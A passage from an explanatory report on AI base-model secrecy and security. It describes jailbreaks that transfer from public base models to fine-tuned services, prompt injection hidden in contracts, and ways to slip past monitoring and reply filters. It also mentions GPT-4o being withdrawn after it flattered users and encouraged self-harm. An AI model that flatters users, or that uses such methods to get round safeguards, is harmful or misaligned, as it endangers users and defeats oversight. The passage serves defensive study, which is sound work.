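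Usage limits can also slow a tester down. Fu and colleagues could hold only about 35 conversations a day with the chat services they attacked. At that rate, with one question per conversation, Stemma's 160 queries would take five days, 3,000 random prompts nearly three months, and 30,000 queries more than two years. But a tester could ask several questions in one conversation or open more accounts, and a paid programming interface usually allows far more traffic.

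A provider could also train its model to evade the test. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their questions come from a well-known public collection, so a provider could change how its model answers questions of that kind. Hu and colleagues found that a provider who knew their exact prompts and word pairs could escape detection completely by fine-tuning against them, but one who knew only the general method and fine-tuned against its own prompts remained detectable in nearly every case.

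A provider trying to hide its base model is at a disadvantage because it can't know which questions a tester will ask. Before launch, it would have to change a wide range of behaviors inherited from the base model without making the product worse. The tester can keep trying new methods for as long as the service is available.

### How much protection secrecy gives

An attacker needs much less certainty than a company that is about to sue. Zhang and colleagues warn that a provenance score shouldn't be the only basis for an accusation, since a false accusation could do serious harm. An attacker who picks the wrong base loses only some time and computing, so a test that narrows the field to three models may be enough for an attacker, even though it would be weak evidence in court.

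A provider often has few base models to choose from, because the base must be good enough, the right size and legally usable. Most published derivatives come from a few families. VentureBeat argued that few Western open models were suitable for Composer 2, so a well-informed outsider would have had reason to suspect a large Chinese one. An attacker with five plausible candidates could skip provenance testing and prepare a jailbreak on each. This would take about five times as much work, but the attacker would need to send only a few extra attempts to the service. If one jailbreak worked much better than the others, that would also suggest which base the service uses.

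Keeping the base model secret helps more against an attacker who gets only one try, such as someone who hides instructions in a contract and never sees the assistant's reply. If that attacker guesses the wrong base, they can't try again with a jailbreak made on another one. But they could still buy a subscription and identify the base first.

Provenance tests and transfer attacks both depend on what a service has kept from its base model, so they should tend to succeed or fail together. A lightly fine-tuned service is easy to identify and easy to attack from its base, and heavy retraining makes both harder. The services that most need to hide their base model are therefore the least able to. There can be exceptions, since a topic filter could block a provenance test but let through a jailbreak hidden in a contract that the service is asked to review.

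How long a base model stays secret depends on how careful the provider is and how heavily it retrains the model. Composer 2's base model stayed secret for about a day because one identifier was visible. A determined tester would probably need days or weeks to identify the base model of a lightly fine-tuned service that answers general questions. The base of a heavily retrained model might stay secret for as long as the model is on sale, with at most rumours about its tokenizer.

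Once the base is known, the provider can make it secret again only by switching to another base and repeating the fine-tuning. Companies do change bases to improve quality. *SWE-2 Models by Cognition* (2026), an entry in LLM Reference's model directory, lists Kimi K3 as the base of Cognition's September 2026 model, while the suspected base of its earlier SWE-1.5 was GLM. Such a change makes an attacker's work on the old base much less useful. Cursor, however, kept the same Kimi checkpoint for Composer 2.5, so anyone who had spent the spring studying that checkpoint could continue their work.

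## How can a provider protect a service whose base model is known?

If outsiders know the base model, the provider has to assume that attackers will use jailbreaks they have already tested. Most defences built into the model do badly against such jailbreaks. One, PGP-Guard, did much better, but it is unclear why it should work, so a provider would be unwise to rely on it alone. Measures outside the model are less affected by what the attacker knows about the base.

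### Existing defences against jailbreaks made on the base

Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences against their own attack, *probe-guided projection* (PGP), which uses probes on the base model's activations to find jailbreaks that are likely to transfer. The table shows the attack's average success rate, in percent, on five fine-tuned versions of each base model.

| Defence | What the provider does | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B | Gemma 7B |
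|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 67.2 |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | 69.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 67.2 |
| In-context defence | Adds examples of refusals to each prompt | 67.4 | 74.0 | 85.2 | 64.4 |
| Self-reminder | Adds an instruction to behave safely | 64.8 | 73.6 | 86.0 | 62.2 |
| Safety examples | Adds 1,000 refusals to the fine-tuning data | 66.6 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 51.6 |
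| Intent-aware training | Adds 1,000 examples labelled with the user's intent | 58.8 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.4 |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to disrupt activations that lead to harmful replies | 54.6 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 52.0 |
| PGP-Guard | Disguises the base model's weights before fine-tuning | 18.2 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 23.4 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, it is

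$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log p(x_s \mid x_1,\dots,x_{s-1})\right).$$

The filter used the fine-tuned model to calculate perplexity and rejected any prompt that scored above 150. It made no difference because the attack produces fairly natural text. The filter might work better against GCG's jailbreaks, which often look like gibberish. But an attacker who knows the base model can estimate a prompt's perplexity before sending it and discard any that the filter would probably reject.

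The two kinds of safety reminder lowered the success rate by at most 5 percentage points on these four models. On Qwen2.5 7B, each lowered it by about 20 points, to between 65% and 67%. Circuit breakers lowered it by 14 to 22 points in the table, but the attack still worked more than half the time.

These results may overstate how well the defences work, because the attack did not account for them. An attacker who expected a provider to use circuit breakers could apply the same published method to their own copy of the base model and develop jailbreaks against it. But Tan and colleagues tested each defence separately, and a combination might work better.

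### How PGP-Guard disguises the weights

In PGP-Guard, Tan and colleagues' own defence, the provider uses a random secret key to shuffle and rescale the base model's weights without changing its outputs. The provider then fine-tunes this altered copy and keeps both the key and the resulting weights private, so an attacker can practise attacks only on the original base model.

The shuffling takes place in the model's feed-forward blocks. Each block turns its input $x$ into several thousand intermediate numbers, then combines them into an output:

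$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that acts on each intermediate number separately. The provider chooses a permutation matrix $P$, which changes only the order of a list, and replaces the weights with

$$W_1' = PW_1, \qquad b_1' = Pb_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2P^\top.$$

The first two changes reorder the intermediate numbers. The third reorders $W_2$ to match, so the block's output stays the same.

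The rescaling takes place in the attention heads. A head multiplies a table of queries $Q$ by a table of keys $K$ to work out which earlier tokens matter. It then uses the result to combine a table of values $V$, which the output weights $W_O$ pass on to the rest of the model. For each head, the provider chooses two random diagonal matrices, $A$ and $B$, and sets

$$Q' = QA, \quad K' = KA^{-1}, \quad V' = VB, \quad W_O' = B^{-1}W_O.$$

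A diagonal matrix multiplies each column by its own factor. If it doubles a number in the query, its inverse halves the matching number in the key, so the product of the two numbers doesn't change. The same cancellation happens between the values and the output weights.

With PGP-Guard, the attack's success rate was between 16% and 34% on all eight base models tested. Fine-tuned models remained about as good at their ordinary tasks. On Llama 2 7B Chat, accuracy on school mathematics was 28.3% without the defence and 29.3% with it. The share of Python replies with valid syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming dataset, and a similar measure fell from 100% to 96.1% on another. Tan and colleagues consider these differences minimal, but a program with valid syntax may still not work, so a provider selling a coding assistant would want a better test.

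They also simulated an attacker who guesses the key. The attacker applied random keys to the base model, fine-tuned the resulting models and used them to prepare jailbreaks. The best of ten guesses gave an average success rate of 29.9% across three base models, compared with 25.3% for an attacker who ignored the defence. Guessing therefore helped very little, and picking the best of ten results overstates the gain. Each guess also took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

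### Why should disguising the weights help?

PGP-Guard's results are hard to reconcile with the mathematics of training. Tan and colleagues don't make this argument themselves, and only the part about shuffling is based on published proofs.

Before fine-tuning, the disguised copy responds to every input exactly as the public base does, so every jailbreak that works on one works on the other. The shuffling and rescaling cancel out within each block, so the activations passed from one layer to the next are also unchanged, although Tan and colleagues argue that the disguise gives the model different internal representations. The attack's probes read these activations. By the measure Angell and colleagues used to predict transfer, the disguised copy and the public base would be identical.

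Any protection must therefore come from fine-tuning. The disguised copy has to learn something different from what the ordinary base would learn from the same data.

Shuffling can't cause this under ordinary training methods. Let $\theta_t$ be the ordinary model's weights after $t$ training steps, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\nabla L$ the gradient of the training loss. If $P$ now stands for the whole reordering of the weights, the gradient for the shuffled model is simply the ordinary gradient in the new order. One step of gradient descent on the shuffled model gives

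$$P\theta_t - \eta P\nabla L(\theta_t) = P\left(\theta_t - \eta\nabla L(\theta_t)\right) = P\theta_{t+1}.$$

The result is the ordinary model's next set of weights in shuffled order. This holds at every later step, so the two finished models behave identically, apart from differences caused by rounding errors and random choices during training.

Most developers fine-tune language models with Adam or a close variant, which adjusts the step size for each weight using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. When a weight moves to a new position, its averages move with it, so nothing else changes. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) prove this for gradient descent and Adam, including for the type of block that PGP-Guard shuffles. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) gives a similar proof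 for gradient descent on small batches of data, provided both models see the same batches. It notes that the result probably doesn't hold for experimental optimisers that are themselves neural networks, but few providers are likely to use them.

Rescaling does change what the model learns. Suppose the disguise multiplies a query weight $q$ by $a$ and divides the matching key weight $k$ by $a$. The gradient for the enlarged query weight is $1/a$ times the usual one. Converting the step back to the original scale divides it by $a$ again. With gradient descent, the changes are

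$$\Delta q = -\frac{\eta}{a^2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial q}, \qquad \Delta k = -\eta a^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial k}.$$

Rescaling in effect gives each attention weight its own learning rate. If $a$ is 2, the query weight changes at a quarter of its usual rate and the key weight at four times. Adam's updates depend little on the overall size of a gradient, so with Adam the rates are about half and double.

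This could make fine-tuning move the model further from its base, particularly if some of the factors are large, but it probably doesn't explain a drop from 70% to 18%. Tan and colleagues' attack worked about equally well at every learning rate they tested on Llama 2 7B Chat, although each test used one rate for the whole model. The protected and unprotected models also had nearly the same error on ordinary test data, so there is no sign that they had learned very different things.

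The success rates against PGP-Guard are also suspiciously low compared with those of attacks from unrelated models. When Tan and colleagues prepared jailbreaks on one base and used them on unprotected models descended from another, many pairings had success rates above 60%, and even jailbreaks from the weakest source, Llama 2 13B, averaged about 37%. If PGP-Guard only broke the link between a service and its base, jailbreaks made on that base should work about as well as those made on an unrelated model, but they did considerably worse.

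One possible explanation is that the disguised model didn't behave identically to the public base. Llama and many other current models record the position of each token by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys before comparing them. Rescaling leaves the outputs of these models unchanged only if both numbers in a pair are scaled by the same factor, a condition missing from the published equations. Software that ignored this condition would damage the model, and fine-tuning might repair its ordinary skills without making the jailbreaks work again. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check by running the jailbreaks on the disguised copy before any fine-tuning. If the disguise preserved the model's behavior, they should work exactly as well as on the public base.

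Testing shuffling and rescaling separately would also help, since Tan and colleagues report results only for the two together. If the argument above is right, shuffling alone will provide no protection, and the enormous number of possible shuffles would add nothing to the security of the key, because an attacker could ignore them all.

### Attacks on the disguise itself

No independent team seems to have published a replication of PGP-Guard or a jailbreak designed to defeat it. Random guessing is a weak test of the defense. A more capable attacker might search for prompts that work across many differently rescaled copies of the base model. The Simulated Ensemble Attack used a similar search to look for pictures that worked despite random changes to the weights. A simpler approach would be to prepare the jailbreak on a different public model. Tan and colleagues don't report testing either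 attack.

PGP-Guard's equations come from *Disrupting Model Merging* by Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), two of whom also worked on PGP-Guard. They used the same disguise to let companies publish fine-tuned models without others *merging* them. Merging combines the weights of several models to get all their skills without further training. It works only if matching weights are in the same positions, so shuffling the weights directly disrupts it. In one test with image classifiers, the disguise lowered a merged model's accuracy from 84.1% to 7.1%. This protection doesn't extend to jailbreaks, which depend on how a model responds to text and not on where its weights are stored.

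An attacker who has the protected weights can mostly undo the disguise. When Wei, Yu and Sakuma simulated an attacker who rearranged and rescaled the protected weights to match the public base as closely as possible, the merged model's accuracy recovered to 80.3%. When a tenth of the weights were randomly set to zero, it recovered to only 64.4%, but the original model's accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

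Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, did this without knowing which disguise the defender had used. Their method relies on fine-tuning making only small changes, typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the weights themselves. The protected weights are therefore almost entirely a disguised copy of the public base. For an attention table with protected weights $W^p$ and public weights $W_{\text{pre}}$, they find the matrix $T$ that minimises

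$$\lVert W^pT - W_{\text{pre}}\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the feed-forward blocks, they match each shuffled row to the public row it most resembles. They prove that this matching recovers the exact order if the total change from fine-tuning is less than half the distance between the base weights and the nearest reshuffled version of them.

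On Qwen2 7B, merged models averaged 49.1% on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and programming. Wei, Yu and Sakuma's disguise reduced the average to 3.1%, and Guo and colleagues restored it to 48.9%.

This doesn't break PGP-Guard on a closed service, because the attacker can't get the protected weights. If the weights leaked, the attacker could prepare jailbreaks on them directly, without the key. But if the provider had reused the key across several products, a leak from one could reveal the key to all of them, so a provider should choose a new key for each model. PGP-Guard can protect a service whose base model is known only if the provider keeps both the key and the fine-tuned weights secret.

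Guo and colleagues also suggest a defence that changes what the model learns. During fine-tuning, it pushes each table of attention weights away from the public version until the difference is at least 5% of the table's original size. When they combined this with a disguise, their attack restored merged image classifiers to only 27.4% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for a disguise alone. The protected models' own accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. There is clearer reason to expect this defence to weaken inherited jailbreaks than to expect shuffling to, but they tested it only against merging.

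### Filters that don't share the base

A provider can use a separate classifier to check requests, replies or both. This protection doesn't depend on keeping the base model secret. But if the contract-review company built both its assistant and its classifier from the same Qwen checkpoint, an attacker could look for a single weakness that affects both.

For example, suppose a jailbreak works on the assistant 70% of the time and a filter misses 10% of jailbreaks. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the attack gets through both 7% of the time. If a shared weakness makes the filter miss half of the jailbreaks that work on the assistant, the attack gets through 35% of the time.

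Using a different public model for the filter avoids this problem, but attackers can still download and study that model, as happened with Meta's Prompt-Guard. A filter whose weights and origin are both private is harder for attackers to practise on. The provider may therefore gain more from keeping its filter secret than from hiding its base model.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a filter based on the finding that jailbreaks made for large models often work on smaller ones too. Small "draft" models process each request before the main model does, so a jailbreak that also works on them can be detected. The filter failed 32.4% less often, on average, than existing filters that check only requests. It correctly handled 98% of harmless requests, the same as existing filters, and added 0.59% to the response time for those requests.

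A draft model from the same family as the service's model might help this kind of filter, because the same jailbreaks are more likely to work on both. However, an attacker who knew the draft model could look for prompts that work only on the main model. The provider would then have to keep the draft model secret, but the base model could be public.

Checking replies can catch a jailbreak however well the prompt hides its purpose, because the attack has to produce harmful content to succeed. Tan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if an automatic judge, a language model based on Llama 2 13B Chat, classified the reply as harmful. A provider that ran the same judge on every reply could therefore have blocked every successful attack in these experiments.

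The judge might not stop real attackers. It was given the original harmful request alongside each reply, whereas a provider has only the jailbreak. Tan and colleagues' jailbreaks did, however, contain the request in plain words. An attacker who expected the check could ask for the reply in code or an obscure language, or spread the request over several conversations. The judge might also block harmless replies, such as an explanation of a contract clause about explosives. Still, the high success rates against defences inside the model are weak evidence of how well the same attack would work against a service that checks its replies.

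### Limits on what the model can do

The most dependable protection against some attacks is to prevent the model from taking harmful actions even when an attacker controls its output. Mistral did this when it stopped Le Chat from displaying external images.

The contract-review company could apply the same principle by giving its assistant access only to the documents for the current case. If the assistant can't send email or open web pages, a malicious instruction hidden in a contract can't make it send those documents to the other side. If customers want it to send email, the company could require a lawyer to approve each message and its recipient. The company has to enforce these limits in ordinary program code, because a prompt injection can override an instruction telling the model not to send email.

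These limits work equally well whether or not the attacker knows the base model. They would work even against someone who had stolen the fine-tuned weights, because the limits aren't part of the model.

Limits on actions can't prevent harm from the model's words, though. A hidden instruction could make the assistant describe an unfair clause as standard, and the lawyer might believe it. The limits also don't stop a customer from using a jailbreak to get dangerous information, because the customer needs only the model's reply. They are most useful for services that can spend money, change records or send information to other people.

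### Monitoring and usage limits

A provider can record requests, limit how many each customer sends and close accounts that appear to be used for attacks. These measures are less effective when attackers know the base model, because they can test jailbreaks on their own computers first, and the provider sees only the ones they then send to the service.

If each jailbreak an attacker sends has a probability $p$ of working, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

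$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a success rate of 70%, two attempts give the attacker a 91% chance of at least one success. At 18%, the rate Tan and colleagues measured for Llama 2 7B with PGP-Guard, the attacker needs 12 attempts for the same chance. In practice, several jailbreaks made on the same base model may fail for the same reason, so the attacker would probably need more attempts in both cases.

Monitoring can therefore make a partial defence much more useful. A defence that still lets through 18% of attacks provides little protection by itself against someone who can keep trying. But twelve requests for dangerous information from one account are easier to notice than two, and a provider that closed accounts after three such requests would stop many attackers who faced the 18% success rate. Attackers can open more accounts, so it also helps to make accounts hard to replace, for example by checking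 each customer's identity.

Usage limits work better against copying a service, which usually takes thousands of queries, than against a jailbreak, which may need only one. Neither usage limits nor monitoring requires a secret base model, but monitoring gives earlier warning when attackers have to practise on the service itself.

### Testing the model before launch

Because the base model's weights are public, the provider can prepare the same attacks on it that an outsider would, and it has the advantage that it can check whether they work on the fine-tuned model. This testing doesn't require secrecy, and the provider should do it before launch because a flaw in a model is hard to repair later.

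The test takes fairly little time to prepare. Tan and colleagues' attack took about three minutes to produce each jailbreak on Llama 2 7B Chat, and GCG took about ten. At those rates, preparing 100 jailbreaks would take about five hours with Tan and colleagues' attack and 17 with GCG. Training the probes adds two or three minutes, once the tester has the fine-tuned models needed to train them.

Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a provider can miss important weaknesses if it tests only the fine-tuned model, even with full access to its weights. On the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded 47.4% of the time with full access to the model it was attacking, while probe-guided projection succeeded 69.6% of the time using only the base model and other fine-tuned versions. A provider that ran only GCG would have underestimated the risk from outsiders.

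The most effective jailbreak method also depends on the model. AutoDAN, which repeatedly rewrites readable jailbreaks and keeps the most successful ones, worked 100% of the time on fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek 7B but 15.8% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B. So a low success rate with one method is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Providers shouldn't assume that the base model's developer has already secured the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested safeguards that developers can build into open-weight models to stop people from retraining them for harmful purposes. It found these safeguards vulnerable to simple attacks that involve no retraining.

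Testing the base model also can't replace testing the finished model, because fine-tuning can add weaknesses. Li, Liu and colleagues surveyed fine-tuning security and found that defences applied at one stage rarely stopped attacks made at another, and that a defence's effectiveness depended on the model's design and previous safety training. A provider therefore needs to test its own combination of model, data and defences, even if each has done well in published experiments.

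The final tests should cover the whole product, including its filters, hidden instructions and permissions. If a jailbreak works on the model but the reply filter reliably blocks it, the provider may decide the remaining risk is acceptable. If the jailbreak also gets past the filter, the provider can use it to improve the filter or add it to the safety training. The provider should prepare new attacks for the next round, because a model can learn to refuse the test prompts without becoming much safer against others. The provider also needs to repeat the tests when researchers publish better attack methods, since attackers can use those methods on the public base model for as long as the service is running.

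## What do customers and researchers gain from openness?

A published base model helps attackers, but it also helps people who want to test it, run it themselves or build on it. Those benefits come from the developer publishing the weights. A provider that names its base model also lets customers know what its service was built on. The law firm that uses the contract-review assistant gets most of the benefits of published weights indirectly, because the assistant's own weights are private, but it could use the base model's name directly.

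### What published weights allow

Researchers can test a published model without its developer's permission and study its internals as well as its replies. Tan, Schaeffer, Angell and their colleagues all needed downloaded weights for their experiments on how attacks transfer. Zingg and colleagues, who are sceptical of many claims about openness, accept that researchers learned much of what they know about language model security by studying open-weight models, then applied that knowledge to closed ones.

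Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) defend openness in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a paper mostly about its dangers. They write that the use of open-weight models without central control is "key to their benefits, enabling more widespread research and decentralization of power". Their example is DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. One of the 22 researchers who wrote the paper works at Hugging Face, which has an obvious interest in open models, but most of the others work at universities, safety organisations or the UK's AI Security Institute.

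Tests of a downloaded model are also more conclusive, because a company that runs the model itself knows that it is using the model it tested. The provider of a closed service can change the model without telling anyone. The contract-review company has this assurance about its base model, but the law firm doesn't have it about the assistant.

A company can run a downloaded model on its own computers and keep confidential documents there. It also can't lose access to the model. When the US government temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through export controls, customers' access depended on decisions by Anthropic and the government. Zingg and colleagues call the independence gained from a downloaded model partial, because its user still needs suitable hardware and somebody to publish the next model.

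Any hosting company can sell access to an open-weight model, and the competition usually lowers the price. Two House committee chairmen who worry about Chinese models still accept that such models can offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization", in a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company chose Qwen for customer service because it is "fast and cheap".

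Customization makes the contract-review company possible. Other groups customize models to support languages that large developers neglect, or to add stricter safety training than the original developer provided. Some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune their models, but keep the results on their own servers and can withdraw them.

### What customers learn from a named base model

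Chesky's remark comes from a letter to Airbnb by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), in which the committees also allege that Chinese models give manipulated answers and suppress other information. The committees are campaigning against the use of Chinese technology, so a customer may not want to take their word for it. A law firm that knows its assistant is built on Qwen can download Qwen and test it on the subjects that matter to its clients. Without knowing this, the firm could test only the assistant, and might not think to ask.

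The firm learns less from a base model's country of origin than it might expect. If the contract-review company runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers, the firm's documents need not be sent to Alibaba. The firm therefore needs to ask where the model runs as well as where it came from.

The firm can also use lineage to check whether several of its products depend on the same model. If its contract assistant and its email filter share a base, one weakness could affect both. If the provider fails, the firm knows which public model another supplier could use to build a replacement.

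*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) adds that customers have reason to check whether later versions of a product still come from the declared base. If a provider changes the base without telling customers, their earlier tests become much less relevant. Knowing a model's base also helps some defenders who have the fine-tuned weights, such as auditors. For example, Zhong and Raghunathan's method for detecting hidden malicious behaviour compares a model with its base and works less well when the base is unavailable.

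Customers who learn about the base model from someone else, as happened with Composer 2, may wonder what else the provider has left out.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the Qwen checkpoint behind the contract assistant. When a document has a certain unusual layout, the model treats some of the text in the document as instructions from the user. Someone negotiating against the law firm could exploit this to make the assistant misdescribe a clause. The researcher tells Alibaba and publishes a warning 30 days later so that everyone else can protect themselves.

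In this invented example, the contract-review company either names its exact checkpoint both publicly and in a record for customers, or keeps no useful record.

| Day | With a lineage record | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher searches for services built on the checkpoint and warns the company | The researcher doesn't know that the company is affected |
| 2 | The company reproduces the flaw and starts converting documents to plain text, which blocks it | Nothing happens |
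| 30 | The warning appears, and the law firm's software matches it to the assistant overnight | The warning appears, and the law firm sees no connection |
| 45 | The company finishes fine-tuning a repaired checkpoint and updates the record | Attackers can try the flaw on the assistant |
| 120 | | A lawyer notices a false summary, and the company starts investigating |
| 160 | | The company finishes its repair |

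The company has a temporary defence four weeks before attackers can read about the flaw if it has the record, but otherwise the service is exposed for at least 90 days after publication.

The company could have avoided most of the delay by keeping a private record of its base model and watching for warnings about it. That can be difficult, because the engineer who chose the model may have left, or the company may have started from somebody else's fine-tuned version and never learned which base model it came from. Nikolić and colleagues designed their provenance test with this problem in mind, since an organisation has to find the affected models before it can withdraw, retrain or strengthen them.

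The law firm could also have made its overnight match from a confidential record for customers. But a researcher with no connection to the company can warn it in advance only if the naming is public. Attackers can also use public naming to learn which services to try on day 30. This could do a lot of harm to a company that ignored the warning, but does little harm to one that acted on it.

Real lineage records are much worse than the one in the example. Hugging Face's label for a model's parent is optional, and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for verifying lineage, cites Horwitz and colleagues' finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to help fill the gaps.

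*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) shows how missing information about parent models limits the search for affected models. Of 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable, only 3,765 declared a parent, and 57 of those parents were also flagged. Among the flagged models, 136 had served as the base for 419 others. These numbers are small, and a flagged parent and child could have separate problems. But researchers can't use the records to check the parents of the 13,212 flagged models that named none, and the figures don't include private services.

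### Bills of materials

Software companies can already record what their products contain in a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of a program's components, their versions and their suppliers. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a customer can search its lists for every product that includes that component. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and agencies from several other countries issued the current official guidance for ordinary software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

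*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that ordinary lists omit much of what matters in an AI system, including its datasets and the training stages that produced the model. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on what to add. The table applies some of the entries from that guidance to the contract assistant.

| Entry in the G7 guidance | What the company might write | How the law firm could use it |
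|---|---|---|
| Model version | Contract assistant 3.2 | To identify the product |
| Model producer | Alibaba for the original training, the company for fine-tuning | To know whom to contact |
| Model description, including lineage | The exact Qwen checkpoint | To match warnings about the base |
| Model hash value | The hash of the fine-tuned weights | To see whether the model has changed |
| Model training properties | LoRA fine-tuning on annotated contracts | To judge how much of the base remains |
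| Vulnerability referencing | A link to known flaws | To check whether the company has responded |

The lineage entry has to be precise. Listing only "Qwen" would be almost useless, because a flaw in one Qwen model may be absent from the others. The hash of the fine-tuned model doesn't identify the base either, since even a tiny change to the weights produces a completely different hash, so the company would also need to give the hash of the original checkpoint. The guidance asks for information about the predecessor model but doesn't specify how much detail to give.

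The law firm would have to trust these entries, because it never receives the weights and can't calculate the hash itself. The G7 group also warns that a list isn't enough without tools that connect it to security warnings. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency that helped write the G7 guidance, expects a list with such tools to shorten the response to newly discovered flaws. Neither document measures how much time a list would save.

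Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of the information needed for an AI bill of materials is already public. They ran an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. Every bill of materials it generated had the basic fields the format requires, but information about limitations, safety and responsible use was often thin or missing. A generator can only organise what a developer has written down, so it would also copy a false statement about a model's parent into an official-looking list.

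### The argument from open-source software

Many supporters of open models argue that openness makes these models safer, as it is supposed to do for software.

The "many eyes" principle holds that enough independent reviewers will find every bug. For example, 300 reviewers who each have an independent 1% chance of finding a particular flaw have a 95% chance between them. But some of the people looking are attackers. If defenders find flaws at an average rate $\lambda_D$ and attackers at a rate $\lambda_A$, and both rates are constant, the probability that a defender finds a given flaw first is

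$$\frac{\lambda_D}{\lambda_D+\lambda_A}.$$

Publishing a system may double the rates at which both attackers and defenders find flaws, which leaves the probability that defenders find a flaw first unchanged. In that case, openness improves security only if it attracts proportionally more defenders, or if their discoveries lead to lasting repairs. In 2002, the security researcher Ross Anderson argued more generally, on theoretical grounds, that openness can help attackers and defenders equally. Zingg and colleagues cite his argument along with a study that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of flaws. They also cite Heartbleed, a serious bug in widely used public encryption code that went unreported for about two years.

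The other idea is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. A good key is very hard to guess and easy to replace, but the name of a base model is neither. If an attacker has five equally plausible candidates, the name provides about 2.3 bits of secrecy ($\log_2 5$), compared with 128 bits or more for a modern encryption key. To replace the name, the provider would have to fine-tune a different model.

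Kerckhoffs's principle is a strong argument against relying on the secrecy of the base model, and for defences such as limits on what the assistant can do. It's a weaker argument for naming the base model, since a provider can keep the name secret without relying on that secrecy for security. The principle also doesn't guarantee that a model will be safe once its design is known. The provider's fine-tuned weights are secret and hard to guess, as a key should be, but an attacker can use a jailbreak inherited from the base model without having them.

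### Where models differ from software

Zingg and colleagues argue that the comparison with open-source software fails in four ways. They write about fully open, downloadable models, and some of their objections are much weaker when a company runs the model as a service.

Anyone can rebuild an open-source program from its code and check that the result matches the published program bit for bit. Publishing a large model's data and training code doesn't allow the same check, so customers and researchers can't use it to rule out tampering with a base model. Customers of a hosted service can verify even less, because they can't confirm which model is answering.

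*Attested training* might eventually solve part of the problem. The processor runs the training program in a protected area, measures the program's code, and signs the measurement with a key certified by the chipmaker. The signed report also contains hashes of the training data and the finished weights, so any later substitution could be detected. Users have to trust the chipmaker instead of the developer. So far researchers have made this work only for small models and for fine-tuning. The contract-review company does fine-tuning, so it could perhaps use the method to prove to an auditor that its assistant came from the checkpoint it named. In the meantime, provenance tests can check a claim about lineage without repeating any training.

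The difficulty of patching models is a more serious objection for downloaded models than for hosted ones. Repairing the weights is equally hard in both cases, but a hosted service has other options. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and which the company could not have recalled. The contract-review company can also withdraw a bad version of its assistant, or put a filter in front of it that customers can't remove, but it has no control over the copies of Qwen on other people's computers.

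The third objection is that a patch may not protect the people at risk. Someone who updates a web browser protects themselves, but a person who uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack has no reason to install the safer version, and their victims have no copy to update. This is probably the strongest of the four objections for downloaded models. On a hosted service, the provider updates the model for everyone, including the attacker.

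That attacker may switch to a downloaded copy of the base model. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, so someone who only wants dangerous information that Qwen already contains has little need to jailbreak a contract assistant. The provider has more reason to worry about attacks on its customers, such as prompt injections that leak documents or falsify summaries. Repairing the service does protect customers from those attacks.

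A programmer might spot a missing check by reading source code, but a reviewer won't find a flaw by looking through a model's billions of weights, and the training data is too large to inspect closely. This is equally true of hosted and downloaded models, and a closed developer's own engineers have the same difficulty. Outside review is therefore less effective, but it is still useful because researchers can find flaws by experiment. Robust Intelligence found the weakness in Meta's Prompt-Guard after comparing its weights with those of its base model, although nobody could have found it just by reading either set of weights.

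Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours the attacker, mainly because models are hard to patch and patches don't protect third parties. Both reasons are much weaker for a hosted service, so the conclusion is less convincing there. But this doesn't show that openness favours the defender, because attackers can still practise on the base model, and nobody has measured whether outside research on a base model prevents more harm to the services built on it than it enables.

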